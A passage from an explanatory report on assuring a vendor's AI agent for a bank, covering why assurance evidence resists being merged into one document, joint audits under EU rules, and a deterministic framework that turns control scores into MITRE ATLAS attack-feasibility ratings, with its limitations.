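A more practical problem is that the artifacts expire at different times. The bank compares version strings every day and repeats its red-team test every quarter, while a SOC 2 report may cover a year and an ISO certificate can last three. A combined document would last only a day if it expired with its shortest-lived part, but if it expired with its longest-lived part, it could describe an agent that the vendor replaced two years earlier.

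Confidentiality may be the hardest obstacle to putting everything in a single document. A registry entry is useful because anyone can read it, but a good red-team report contains attacks that worked, so publishing it would help the next attacker. The bank's own case is even more sensitive because it lists every gap the bank hasn't closed. A single document would have to be either public and vague or detailed and secret, and splitting it into a public summary and a secret annex would make it two documents.

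A buyer can test any bundle by asking who wrote each part, when, and about what. For STAR Level 2, the supplier wrote the questionnaire answers, a language model graded them, and an auditor examined the supplier at another time. If the audit lapsed, the answers would remain, and the buyer would need to know which part had expired. The badge is useful because the supplier assembles the parts once and the buyer finds them in one place. But it adds no evidence beyond those parts, and bundling them doesn't make them independent.

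Buyers can also share the cost without merging the documents. Under the EU's financial rules, firms that use the same technology supplier may organise audits and security tests jointly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* also lets them use certificates and the supplier's audit reports, but they "shall not over time rely solely" on these. For example, five banks could jointly pay for one demanding test attack on the vendor's agent, and then each check its own account permissions.

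The assurance case could serve as the single document, since it brings everything together. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) provides reusable templates for the claims, arguments and evidence, which would save some of the writing. But another bank that bought the same agent could reuse only part of the case. The evidence on the model and version might carry over, while the evidence on records and refunds would be about the first bank's software.

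### Ratings from fixed rules

In October 2026, three researchers at the University of Southampton proposed a way to take much of the judgement out of combining evidence. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, turn engineering records into security ratings by rules that a computer applies. The method works in four steps:

1. A person looks in specified files for evidence of each of 62 controls and scores it from 0 to 3. For limits on how often someone can use the system, no limit scores 0, a fixed limit 1, a limit per customer 2 and a limit that adapts 3.
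2. The rules combine the scores into a strength for each defence listed in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Some controls are mandatory for a defence, and the lowest of their scores counts. Others are alternatives, and the highest counts. The defence gets the lower of the two results.
3. For each type of attack, the designers have marked some defences as core and others as optional. The rules then rate how feasible the attack is, from 0 to 3, with 3 the easiest for the attacker. A core defence at strength 0 always gives a rating of 3. A core defence at 1, or an optional one at 0, gives at least 2.
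4. The system's owner separately rates the harm that each attack would do, also from 0 to 3.

Suppose the core defence against an attack that needs thousands of queries has two mandatory controls, and the bank's agent scores 2 for access control and 0 for usage limits. The defence takes the lower score, 0, so the attack gets the worst rating, 3. If the bank adds a fixed limit on messages, the lower score becomes 1 and the rating can fall to 2. Raising access control to 3 instead would leave the rating at 3. In this part of the method, good scores elsewhere can't compensate for a missing core defence, as they could in an average.

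The same scores always give the same ratings. The researchers also used a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to check the rules over every possible combination of scores. In 302 checks, it found no combination without a rating and none in which strengthening a control made a rating worse. This shows that the rules are consistent, but not that an attack rated 3 is easier in practice than one rated 1.

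The main test used five open-source projects, 15 of the 62 controls and 54 types of attack. Huang and colleagues scored each project, then changed the scores as if its developers had raised as many as eight controls to the top level. A total built from the attack ratings fell by between 7% and 18%. Every project still had at least one attack at the worst rating, and KServe, a program for running AI models, still had 19.

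They also made real changes to copies of two projects, adding an automatic bill of materials and a security scan of the code. In each copy, one of the 54 attacks moved down by one level. So the ratings respond to real engineering work, though only slightly when the work leaves out core defences. Nobody attacked any of the projects, so the test doesn't show whether the changes made them harder to break into.

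The method still relies on several unverified assumptions, starting with the reliability of the scores. When a second person scored two of the projects, the two assessors agreed on 18 of 30 scores and were within one level on 29. Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences are unlikely to dominate the ratings. But in 7 of the 12 disagreements, only one assessor gave a 0, and the rules are most severe for a 0. The largest disagreement was over security scanning in KServe, which one assessor scored 0 and the other 2. The copy of KServe with the added scan got credit for rising from 0 to 3, but the second assessor's score implies that KServe already had some scanning.

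The records are also weaker than the term "engineering evidence" suggests. For 10 of the 15 controls, only documentation counted as evidence, such as a project's README, the introductory page its developers write. A README that describes good access control is a self-report, like a ticked box on a questionnaire. The researchers say clearer evidence requirements would help where documents describe a safeguard that nothing enforces.

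People also wrote the rules, and different rules can greatly change the results. When Huang and colleagues treated every control as mandatory, all five projects got the worst rating on all 54 attacks, and the eight improvements made no difference. They recommend checking for this problem before using a set of rules. For the test, they gave every attack the same harm rating because they couldn't know how anyone used the projects.

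For the bank, the largest gap is that the 15 tested controls included neither filters against prompt injection nor red-team testing of language models, though both are on the full list. The method is meant for audits, comparisons and tracking changes, not for estimating how often attacks happen. The bank could apply one fixed set of rules to the vendor's records in November and again in March, and ask about every rating that got worse. It would attach the results to rows 5 and 7 of its case, but it would still need people to attack the agent for row 4.
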